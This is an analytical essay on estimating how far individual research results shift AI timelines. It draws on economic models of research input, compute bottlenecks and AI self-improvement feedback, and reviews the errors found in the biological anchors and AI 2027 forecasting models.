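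How much the delay mattered therefore depends on what the models of 2020 and 2021 could have done with the technique. People could test this by running those models on mathematical problems with and without written steps. If the steps made little difference, the early discovery was of little use until better models arrived. A large improvement would strengthen Conjecture's case, though it would still have to show that labs would have built on the idea sooner.

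### Were large language models a contingent path?

Replaceability is harder to judge when a result changes the direction of a field. Conjecture claimed that researchers might have stayed with symbolic systems or small networks. It accepted that large, general systems may be easier to improve, but argued that science often fails to take the most efficient path.

Christiano said more generally that he puts more weight on fundamentals and less on chance, in AI and other technologies. Cheaper computation makes large models more attractive every year, whoever builds the first one. The scaling experiments give this view some support because the transformer's advantage grows with size, so anyone who trained both transformers and LSTMs at a large enough scale would have noticed it. Even a field that stuck with LSTMs would have been about four years behind in 2023, on the extrapolation above, and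 would presumably have reached the same abilities later.

But that calculation assumes that people would have kept spending more on language models, which Conjecture doubts. Without impressive results from GPT-2 and GPT-3, budgets might have grown more slowly, and nobody would have discovered the advantage of scale until someone paid to look for it. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could have brought that discovery forward by several years even if someone was certain to make it eventually. The same evidence makes it unlikely that nobody would ever have made it, so a good estimate would put most of the probability on delays of a few years.

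### Three pictures of progress

The group had compared two pictures of progress, and the commenter from AI Impacts described a third. Each of the three implies something different about how long a lead lasts.

In the first model, progress follows a trend that depends only on time, and the quality of AI at time t is drawn from a normal distribution centred on G₀exp(At). Suppose a result is 30 days ahead of the trend. The trend catches up by one day each day, so the lead is gone after 30 days. The result brings advanced AI forward only if it reaches the required level itself, and then by at most 30 days.

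The model in Whitfill and colleagues' paper is a milder version of this. In it, algorithms improve only through experiments, and growth in the computation available for experiments sets their long-run path. If a disturbance moves algorithms off that path, the gap halves every some number of months. A 30-day lead shrinks to about 42 minutes after five years if the gap halves every six months, or to about 22 hours if it halves every year.

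In the second model, random advances accumulate, so removing one permanently lowers the field's level of progress by a fixed percentage. On average, the number of days by which that advance puts the field ahead therefore never shrinks.

The actual shift can differ a lot from the average, however. Suppose advances of equal size arrive every three months, and a small paper contributes 4% as much as one of them. Usually the paper doesn't change the date, because the advance that brings AI past the required level would have done so anyway. About one time in 25, the field would fall just short without the paper and have to wait three months for the next advance. The expected shift is therefore 4% of three months, or nearly four days, though the paper almost never shifts the date by that amount.

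In the third picture, which the commenter thought closest to reality, researchers draw from a limited stock of possible advances, each of which can be found only once. The commenter didn't work out how the lead changes, but it can be calculated in two steps if all the advances are equally easy to find. First, the gap in capability shrinks as the stock does, because others might have made the early discovery later themselves. If half the stock is left when AI arrives, there is a 50% chance that nobody else would have made that discovery. Second, dividing the remaining gap by the speed of progress at that point gives the lead in days.

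If research effort stays constant, progress slows as the stock runs down. Once half the stock is used up, the gap and the speed have both halved, so a 30-day lead is still 30 days. If effort grows just enough to keep progress steady, only the gap halves, and the lead falls to 15 days. That matches Christiano's guess that about half of a lead disappears, but only if the field has used up half the stock by then. If it has used up a tenth, 27 days remain.

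AI Impacts tested only the first two pictures. If progress follows a fixed trend, a slow period should come after a large advance while the trend catches up. The commenter concluded that this doesn't happen, which favours the second picture.

The comment's wording leaves some doubt about this. The commenter first writes that the group did not find evidence that the size of an advance was independent of the time since the last one, then restates this as a finding that large advances have no later effect. The first statement doesn't establish the second, though the commenter may have meant to write that the group found no evidence of a connection.

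The commenter acknowledged that the dataset was small, that the group used no formal statistics, and that it chose its hypotheses because they seemed widely held and were easy to check. The group left out the hypothesis that advances come from a limited stock because progress in its data was not slowing down. But growing effort can keep progress steady while the stock runs down, so the absence of a slowdown doesn't rule out a limited stock. If the stock is large, removing one advance barely changes how fast researchers find the rest, so the test could not have distinguished a limited stock from an unlimited one.

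## What would a mechanistic account of AI progress contain, and how much of it exists?

Conjecture's graph has no equations because nobody had a good enough account of what drives AI progress. Brundage (2015) had similarly complained in *Modeling Progress in AI* that people who argued about an intelligence explosion or about automation and jobs all relied on some theory of how AI improves, but rarely specified it in enough detail to test its assumptions.

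Brundage listed some of what a proper model would need to include. Better hardware improves AI directly, because the same algorithm can run faster or at a larger size, and indirectly, because researchers can run more experiments. Better software can also make more hardware usable, for instance by splitting one training run among many machines. The model would also need a measure of human effort, such as research years adjusted for quality.

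Economists and AI researchers have since written many of these links down as equations. Using them to estimate a timeline shift requires knowing how research input becomes better algorithms, how well researchers and computation can replace each other, how investors respond to visible results, how results spread between laboratories, and how much AI systems add to AI research. Nobody has measured all of these or tested a model that combines them, but a few shifts don't depend on the missing numbers.

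### How research input becomes ideas

Economists summarise this link with the return to research, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Doubling the effort quadruples efficiency if the return is 2 and raises it by 41% if the return is 0.5. The return is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work and when each new improvement is much harder to find than the last.

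Improvements seem to get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady progress takes ever more research in industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors, and studies of software suggest the same. Tadepalli gives two examples of AI discoveries that researchers have already made and can't make again: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data.

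How quickly improvements get harder to find is much less certain. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimates the return in five areas of software:

| Area | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (single best estimate) |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Programs that solve logical formulas | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 0.25 to 3.10 |

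The ranges are 90% intervals. Chess has the best data, and none of these areas is language modelling. For recent AI, Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 on efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, takes a return of about 1.25 from *Estimating Idea Production*. The return is the ratio of two exponents. *GATE* sets the first at 0.4, which makes the second 0.32, with about tenfold uncertainty. But its next calculation uses 0.14 instead of 0.4, which would make the return about 0.44.

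Cunningham and colleagues use a return of 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both grown about threefold a year. *Estimating Idea Production* warns against estimating the return by dividing one growth rate by the other, which probably overestimates it substantially in the paper's chess data.

Many timeline shifts can be estimated without knowing the return, though. As with the $2 billion discovery, a lasting 1% increase in research input can bring AI forward by at most the time the input would have taken to grow by 1% anyway, which is about 3.3 days if research input triples every year. A higher return increases the progress from the extra 1%, but it also increases the progress made on an ordinary day, and the two effects cancel out.

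The growth rate of research input does matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grow two- to threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. At those rates, a lasting 1% increase in input brings progress forward by at most three to five days, compared with 20 days in the earlier example of 20% annual growth. So we know the direction of this effect, and we know its size to within a small factor as long as input keeps growing at its recent pace.

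### Researchers or computation?

When chips are scarce, researchers can design their experiments more carefully. When researchers are scarce, a laboratory can run more experiments and think less about each one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a standard formula from economics:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

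F is effective research input, K is the computation available for research, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computation. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily computation and labour can replace each other. Substitution is easy if σ is well above 1. If σ is near 0, a laboratory needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding computation achieves almost nothing.

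Suppose two fields use the same methods, with σ = 0.5 and equal weights. The first has 1 unit of labour and 9 of computation, and the second has the reverse. The formula then simplifies to 2KL/(K + L), which gives both fields a research input of 1.8. A tool that makes every researcher 10% more productive would raise research input by 8.9% in the first field, where labour is scarce, and by 0.9% in the second, where computation is scarce. If each field had ten years of work left at its old pace, the tool would bring AI forward by almost ten months in the first and by about one month in the second.

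With σ = 2, the result reverses:

| Ease of substitution | Shift when labour is scarce | Shift when computation is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult (σ = 0.5) | 9.8 months | 1.1 months |
| Easy (σ = 2) | 2.9 months | 8.3 months |

When researchers and chips can easily replace each other, a field with many researchers and few chips gets most of its progress from the researchers, so a tool that makes them more productive helps a lot. Without knowing σ, which measures how easily one input replaces the other, we can't tell which field the tool would help more.

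Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If firms responded by using far more computation per employee, computation is probably a good substitute for labour. This comparison gave σ = 2.58.

But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at close to full scale needed much more computation. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computation, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates have opposite implications for a tool that saves labour, and Whitfill and Wu aren't sure which is right.

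The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much computation as training in all of them, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that puts 90% of research and development computation into experiments and 10% into final training runs, which would make the ratio nine to one instead of one to three. The reports may define research differently, and an error in the assumed ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over time.

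Laboratories could settle this by giving teams random amounts of labour and computation. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest instead asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

We can estimate the effect of a small change without knowing σ, because a firm that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to how much a small percentage increase in it would help. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If research budgets divide the same way, making researchers 10% more productive adds about 3% to research input. That saves just under four months over ten years of steady work, or at most about 11 days if research input triples every year. We can therefore roughly estimate how much time a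 small improvement saves, but for a tool that makes researchers ten times as productive, we know only that it would save time.

### What a slowdown in computing would do

The main model in the computing-slowdown paper by Whitfill and colleagues is an extreme case in which algorithms improve only through experiments, so the number of researchers doesn't matter. Algorithmic progress grows in proportion to experimental computation, and time horizons depend on both algorithms and training computation. If the growth rate of computation halves, the growth rate of time horizons eventually halves too.

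They tested part of this theory on the two families of models behind their estimate of algorithmic progress, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same algorithms but were trained with different amounts of computation. If the theory is right, time horizon should rise with computation along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in each family. After accounting for differences between families and tests, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, or about 95% with a correction for how efficiently each model used its training budget. The line levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this result decisive, and other theories would also predict a straight line.

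They forecast the effect of a slowdown using OpenAI's own projection of its spending on computation, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if computing growth continued at its past rate. The delay for 80% reliability is longer, at seven years, because AI reaches harder targets later and more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

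These delays are far longer than any a typical paper could cause. They also depend on a single company's projection, and the authors call the scenario mainly illustrative. But the scenario's underlying rule is useful. If computation grows 1% more slowly (at 0.99% a month instead of 1%, for example), the remaining time increases by about 1%, or five weeks for a target ten years away.

Adding labour to the model slightly reduces the slowdown it predicts when computing growth falls. Suppose the return to research is 1, labour accounts for a third of research input, and the number of researchers keeps growing as before. If computing growth halves, time horizons grow at 58% of their old rate, compared with 50% in the version without labour. Most of the slowdown remains because training and experiments both still need chips. This version assumes that researchers and chips can partly replace each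 other, and the slowdown would be milder if they could do so easily.

Computation can also limit how much a new algorithm helps after someone has found it. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training computation. If A is 10 and T is 5, capability is 25. Raising A to 11 changes nothing until T exceeds 10, so a new algorithm doesn't shift timelines until training budgets have grown enough. They add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, researchers might look for algorithms that improve small runs.

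A lasting slowdown in computing growth would almost certainly delay AI. We know how long the delay would be only within particular models, and the main model assumes that AI researchers could not make up for missing chips.

### Tasks that hold up the rest

Labour and computation are broad categories, and a new tool usually helps with only a few tasks. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as many tasks that all contribute to the result. People can do every task, and machines can do some. A bottleneck parameter determines how much the slow tasks hold up the fast ones. At Jones's preferred value of −1, the tasks combine as labour and computation do in the example with σ = 0.5.

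Suppose machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. Progress speeds up by a factor of only 1/(1 − 1/3)², or 2.25, because people still have to do everything else. If AI does half of the machine tasks, the rest involve things like microscopes and buildings, and only the AI becomes infinitely productive, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.44.

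Automating more tasks matters much more. If infinitely productive machines also take over a quarter of the tasks people do now, progress can become at most four times as fast. If they take over 90%, the limit is 225 times. A tenfold acceleration requires automating about half of the tasks people do now, however good the machines are.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the effect of a research tool. If a task takes 1% of the field's research budget and a tool makes it free, research becomes about 2% faster. Over ten years of steady work, this brings AI forward by at most 73 days, or about a week if research input triples every year. A safety team that releases a better debugging tool can therefore work out an upper limit on its effect from debugging's share of the budget, without knowing exactly how good the tool is.

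The limit depends on the bottleneck parameter. Jones bases his value partly on earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where the median was about −1. That work was about teams of people, so it may not apply to combinations of people and machines. Jones also points out that computers can do statistical calculations in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much.

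Jones thinks highly capable AI could greatly speed up progress in pure mathematics or software design, where almost all the work is thinking, but might add little in particle physics, where experiments take up much of the effort. AI research involves both kinds of work, since writing training code resembles software design, while testing it on thousands of chips is more like particle physics. Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data which kind of field AI research resembles more.

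### Investment after a visible result

A result that attracts money can shift timelines even if other researchers never use it. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in an extended model, where more capable AI produces more revenue or output, which pays for more chips and data. To use that model, they would need five more elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

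There is little direct evidence on how much a laboratory's budget grows when its AI improves, the quantity that matters most here. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors pay for most of their spending. Those investors respond to what they expect AI to do, which may have little to do with its measured effects so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years.

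If we knew how much money a result attracted, we could convert that to time fairly easily. In the argument about ChatGPT, Christiano considered a 2% to 5% increase in investment. If research input triples every year and the extra investment caused a lasting increase of the same percentage in that input, AI would arrive at most 7 to 16 days earlier. Christiano himself guessed one to two weeks.

Visible progress can also provoke opposition. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. Some of that computing capacity may have moved elsewhere. Visible progress probably increases investment on average, though by an unknown amount, but a result that alarms people could raise or lower it.

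### How results spread between laboratories

In Whitfill and Wu's equations, each company has its own algorithms and cannot learn from the others. Tadepalli's model has a single level of technology for the whole field. Real laboratories are somewhere in between, since they publish papers and hire each other's staff but keep some methods secret.

How much a research result changes AI timelines depends heavily on who learns of it. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of the next, and a published result saves a month for anyone who uses it. If only the second laboratory adopts it, it is still five months behind, and the date when AI first arrives doesn't change. If the leader adopts it, AI arrives a month earlier. If the leader had already found the method in secret, publishing it doesn't change the arrival date.

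In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. Most of the 25 came from leading AI companies and universities. Of the 20 who answered clearly when asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release.

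The most common reason given for secrecy, mentioned in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned limited computation, since chips used to serve customers can't also be used for research. But ten said companies would need to release products to raise money and earn revenue. These are the expectations of the 25 people who took part, out of 182 invited. They also concern the release of AI systems rather than research methods, many of which can spread through a paper or a conversation.

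Secrecy between laboratories has two opposite effects on how much a published safety result shifts timelines. It makes outside results more valuable, because each laboratory has to discover more for itself, but it also makes the leading laboratory more likely to already know what outsiders think is new. Without data on how long methods take to move between laboratories, we don't know whether secrecy makes a typical shift larger or smaller, or by how much.

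### When AI systems do AI research

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI speeds up AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. They ask whether the loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in people, chips or other outside inputs. This happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

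- the return to research
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

They set the first number to 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests, and get about 6.5, so tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the index. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

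The best available figure for the second number comes from Anthropic's staff, who reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a rise of 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only the research tasks that people do with AI. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

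That conclusion is sensitive to both inputs. At 9% per point, the loop would be strong enough if the return to research were above about 1.7, which is within the intervals for computer vision and for Tadepalli's estimate. A return of 0.83, as in computer chess, would raise the threshold to about 19% per point. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the recent rate can differ from it. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the 15% threshold.

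The laboratories have published other figures about their own use of AI, which Cunningham and colleagues collect:

| Self-reported figure | What makes it hard to use |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More code is not the same as more research |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025 | Better decisions may save little if experiments are slow |
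| OpenAI: the share of research computation that goes to running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI gave no starting share, though it can't have been above 1% |

All of these figures show an increase, but none gives the gain in research per point of capability. A METR survey of technical workers, which also relied on self-reports, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% per point.

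METR has also measured how much AI agents can speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that spending more on AI agents to do research may not help for long.

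The gains from even a strong feedback loop could run out. If training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them, then eliminating all of that process's computation would only double overall efficiency. AI may also improve faster at research problems whose answers are easy to check than at anything else. That acceleration might not bring forward a date defined by broad capability.

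Tadepalli divides the loop differently, into the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of research it can do with a given number of chips. The remaining human tasks limit progress if AI gets more efficient but can't take on new ones, while taking on more tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same chips over more work. Tadepalli finds that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of his simulations. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the slowest fifth. He leaves out shortages of computation for experiments and training, which could prevent the acceleration in many of the simulations that have one if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate of σ is right.

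Researchers disagree too. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at leading AI companies. The company researchers see more of the latest systems, but they also chose to work for companies that are counting on those systems to succeed.

The strength of the feedback loop has a large effect on when AI arrives but often a smaller one on timeline shifts. If feedback from AI cut the five years in the earlier example to two, 20 days of the 30-day lead would remain instead of 11. Stronger feedback preserves more of the lead, but the shift still can't exceed the original 30 days.

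Research that makes AI systems better at AI research is different, because it strengthens the loop itself. If f, the product of the three numbers, is below 1 and the supply of people and chips keeps growing steadily, then in the simplest version of the model algorithms eventually improve 1/(1 − f) times as fast as they would without the loop. Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9% and 15% put f at about 0.6. Raising f by 10% would then speed up long-run progress by about 18%. The same 10% increase would speed it up by 67% if f were 0.8, and make it ten times as fast if f were 0.9. This kind of research clearly speeds up progress, but nobody can estimate by how much without a much better measurement of f.

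## What does the record of numerical timeline models show?

Forecasters don't have a tested account of AI progress, so they have built timeline models that use guesses to fill the gaps and produce a date. Other people could check the assumptions one at a time, and they found errors that changed the predicted dates by years. Many of those errors would hardly affect an estimate of how much research shifts the timeline, but a few would make it useless.

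### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when somebody would build transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her biological anchors model has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using comparisons with biology.
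2. Lower that requirement each year as algorithms improve.
3. Project how much computation a developer could afford each year.
4. Find the year when the affordable amount passes the required amount.

The first step gave six estimates, ranging from about 10²⁸ operations, based on the computation a human brain does while growing up, to about 10⁴¹, based on all of evolution. Cotra weighted the six by how plausible she found them, which gave a median date of 2050.

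Earlier forecasters had also used the brain as a yardstick. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s.

The clearest mistake in Cotra's inputs was her estimate of the speed of algorithmic progress. She assumed the required computation would halve every two to three and a half years. In her main source, a study of six image-recognition models, the halving time was 16 months, and Ho and colleagues later estimated 8.4 months for language models. According to one later review, this input caused most of the error and the others were roughly right.

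Her spending projection did much better. She expected training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. In 2022, a panel of forecasters with good records on other subjects predicted that the most expensive run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050.

The model also left out the possibility that AI would speed up research before transformative AI arrives. Tom Davidson included this speedup in a later model and got a date of 2040. With newer data on computation and algorithms, his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

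Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, kept the structure of Cotra's model but changed her inputs, and arrived at a date of about 2030. Different corrections can lead to the same date, so agreement on 2030 doesn't show which correction is right.

Nobody can grade the 2050 forecast itself yet, because transformative AI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived, and at least one person still defends a median of about 2045 for it.

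### Did the intuition come first?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that Open Philanthropy had let a poorly founded forecast guide its funding. When Kokotajlo commented that he had got a date of 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet, Yudkowsky asked "why not admit that the intuition comes first" and that the parameters are chosen afterwards to match it.

Kokotajlo replied that he thought playing with the model had changed his intuitions, rather than the other way round. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. He didn't mind this much, because he used the model to express and refine his intuitions as well as to change them.

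Another critic suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's answer, and that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. The critic pointed out that her later revisions moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed them mostly to thinking and conversation rather than new events.

The reply was that she had little room to adjust the rate of algorithmic progress, because there was hardly any research on it in 2020. But when she later revised the forecast, she made about five changes that shortened it, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. She therefore had other ways to reach an earlier date, though this doesn't show that pressure kept her from using them.

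Choosing an input before seeing how it affects the forecast date is a better safeguard than relying on memory afterwards. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, did this for one input in 2025 when he estimated how hard it would be for AI to move from each task length to the next, before he knew what his estimates implied for his model. They implied that the model's curve accelerated too much at short task lengths. He kept the curve because he couldn't find an equally simple one that fitted better, but readers now know about the mismatch.

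### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) described the model behind the story's dates in *Timelines Forecast*. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task at a leading AI company 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer.

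The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizons. It starts at 15 minutes, the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80% of the time. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of human work, while Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. They estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.5 months.

Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that progress would slow. The model then speeds up progress as AI contributes more to research, and adds time for making the system fast and cheap.

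Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16.3 doublings. Without counting any speedup from AI research, those doublings take 73 months with a constant doubling time and 37 months with the accelerating curve, so the choice of curve matters as much as anything else in the model.

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique aimed mainly at the accelerating curve. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on), so even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite by about the end of 2028, wherever it starts. If the AI of 2025 had managed only 15-nanosecond tasks, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, the curve would reach ten years only eight months later than it otherwise would.

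The forecasters replied that a model with a much lower starting horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time, because they think the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This removes the absurd result, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should be 10% faster than the last.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave few reasons for that figure. They mentioned a recent speedup in METR's data and a sense that people find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this holds for AI, which has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. To show how little the data could settle, titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's 11 results. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

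The forecasters agreed that their reasoning had been underdeveloped, but they became more confident in acceleration, partly because of METR's point that AI able to do everything human experts can would have an infinite horizon. That point gives little indication of when the acceleration would begin, and Lifland guessed that it would become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months.

### Running the model backwards

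titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past. With the research speedup included, the accelerating curve fitted METR's earlier results badly. The model also implied that in 2022 AI was slowing algorithmic research down to about 0.6 of its unaided speed, although Jurkovic had estimated that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 made it 3% to 30% faster.

A coding mistake explained much of this. The forecasters assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. They meant the extra speed to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5, which makes research 1.87 times as fast as it would be without AI at the halfway point. The code instead grew the whole multiplier exponentially from 1.1 to 8.5, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point and drops below 1 when extended into the past.

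Fixing this moved the median about nine months later. It also made the accelerating curve fit the past much better and the constant-doubling curve fit worse. The forecasters admitted that the better fit was partly luck, because they hadn't run this test before publishing.

The forecasters also corrected problems found by a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few they had found themselves. Together, the corrections moved the median of the time-horizon model, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters described these changes as normal for a young field and paid each critic $500.

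The median wait from publication had nearly doubled, from 28 months to 55, although nothing in the world had changed. But 30% is still a substantial probability, and the forecasters had mainly wanted to show that 2027 was plausible.

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method looked more empirical than it was. They fitted a curve to AI scores on a test of research engineering, but the simulation used dates they had chosen themselves. The write-up listed those dates, but titotal thought most readers would assume they came from the curve. The forecasters clarified the text and later dropped this part of the model.

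### The AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model. The new model still extends METR's trend, but it divides AI research into coding and "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It also assumes that the computation available for experiments limits progress, and that improvements become harder to find as research advances.

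With every input at its median and an accelerating curve, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one predicts December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
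| Slower growth in computation and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computation as well as labour | 1 year |

Part of the first change corrected an assumption the forecasters didn't know they had made. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would improve twice as fast forever, however hard new ideas became to find. The forecasters say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new data did. This is probably the best evidence that writing down a model was useful to them, because it is hard to find an unnoticed assumption in a purely intuitive forecast.

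They still adjust the new model's output. As of 30 December 2025, its median date for AI that can fully automate coding was 2029 with Kokotajlo's inputs, and he moved this to 2030. With Lifland's inputs it was late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He had similarly moved the old model's date from December 2028 to 2030, and thought the later date had held up better.

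Early results were hard to grade because the same result could support a slow trend or a fast one, depending on the starting date. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes. That implies a doubling time of about seven months if measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, or a little over five if measured from the publication of AI 2027 in April. The forecasters calculated the second figure as four months, apparently because they counted one month too few.

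The trend looked faster by April 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In Kokotajlo's December runs, an exponential curve gave full coding automation in 2030 with a doubling time of about four months, and in 2034 with his usual inputs. But he had also worried that METR would stop being able to measure horizons by 2027, and in May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The best data for testing these forecasts are therefore running out before the forecast dates.

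### When errors in the date cancel

To estimate how much a piece of research shifts a timeline, one would run a model with and without the research and subtract one forecast date from the other. Any error that moves both dates equally cancels out.

We can try this with a simplified version of the AI 2027 model that leaves out the time needed to make the system fast and cheap. Suppose one research result makes AI's time horizon 5% longer, once, and a separate tool makes all progress 1% faster from now on. Suppose also that nobody else would have produced either one. The first row below uses Lifland's ten-year target, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months and no speedup from AI research. Each of the other rows differs from the first only as labeled.

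| Version of the model | Months until a superhuman coder | Shift from a 5% longer horizon | Shift from 1% faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 73 | 9.6 days | 22 days |
| Target of a month and a half | 45 | 9.6 days | 14 days |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 37 | 10.1 days | 11 days |
| AI speeds up research, with the coding error | 38 | 9.2 days | 12 days |
| AI speeds up research, with the error fixed | 48 | 9.2 days | 14 days |
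| Doubling time of seven months | 114 | 15 days | 34 days |
| Research input grows on its own schedule | 73 | 2.8 days | 13 days |

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about the target by a factor of 80, which moves the date by more than two years. This disagreement doesn't affect the shift from the 5% gain, because the runs with and without the gain have to reach the same target at the same speed. The coding error moves the date by about nine months. It doesn't affect that shift either, because it barely changes how fast the field is progressing when the result appears.

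An error in the doubling time doesn't cancel completely when estimating the shift. If the true figure is seven months, a 5% gain shifts the date by 15 days instead of 9.6. The error in the shift is about five days, compared with more than three years for the date itself.

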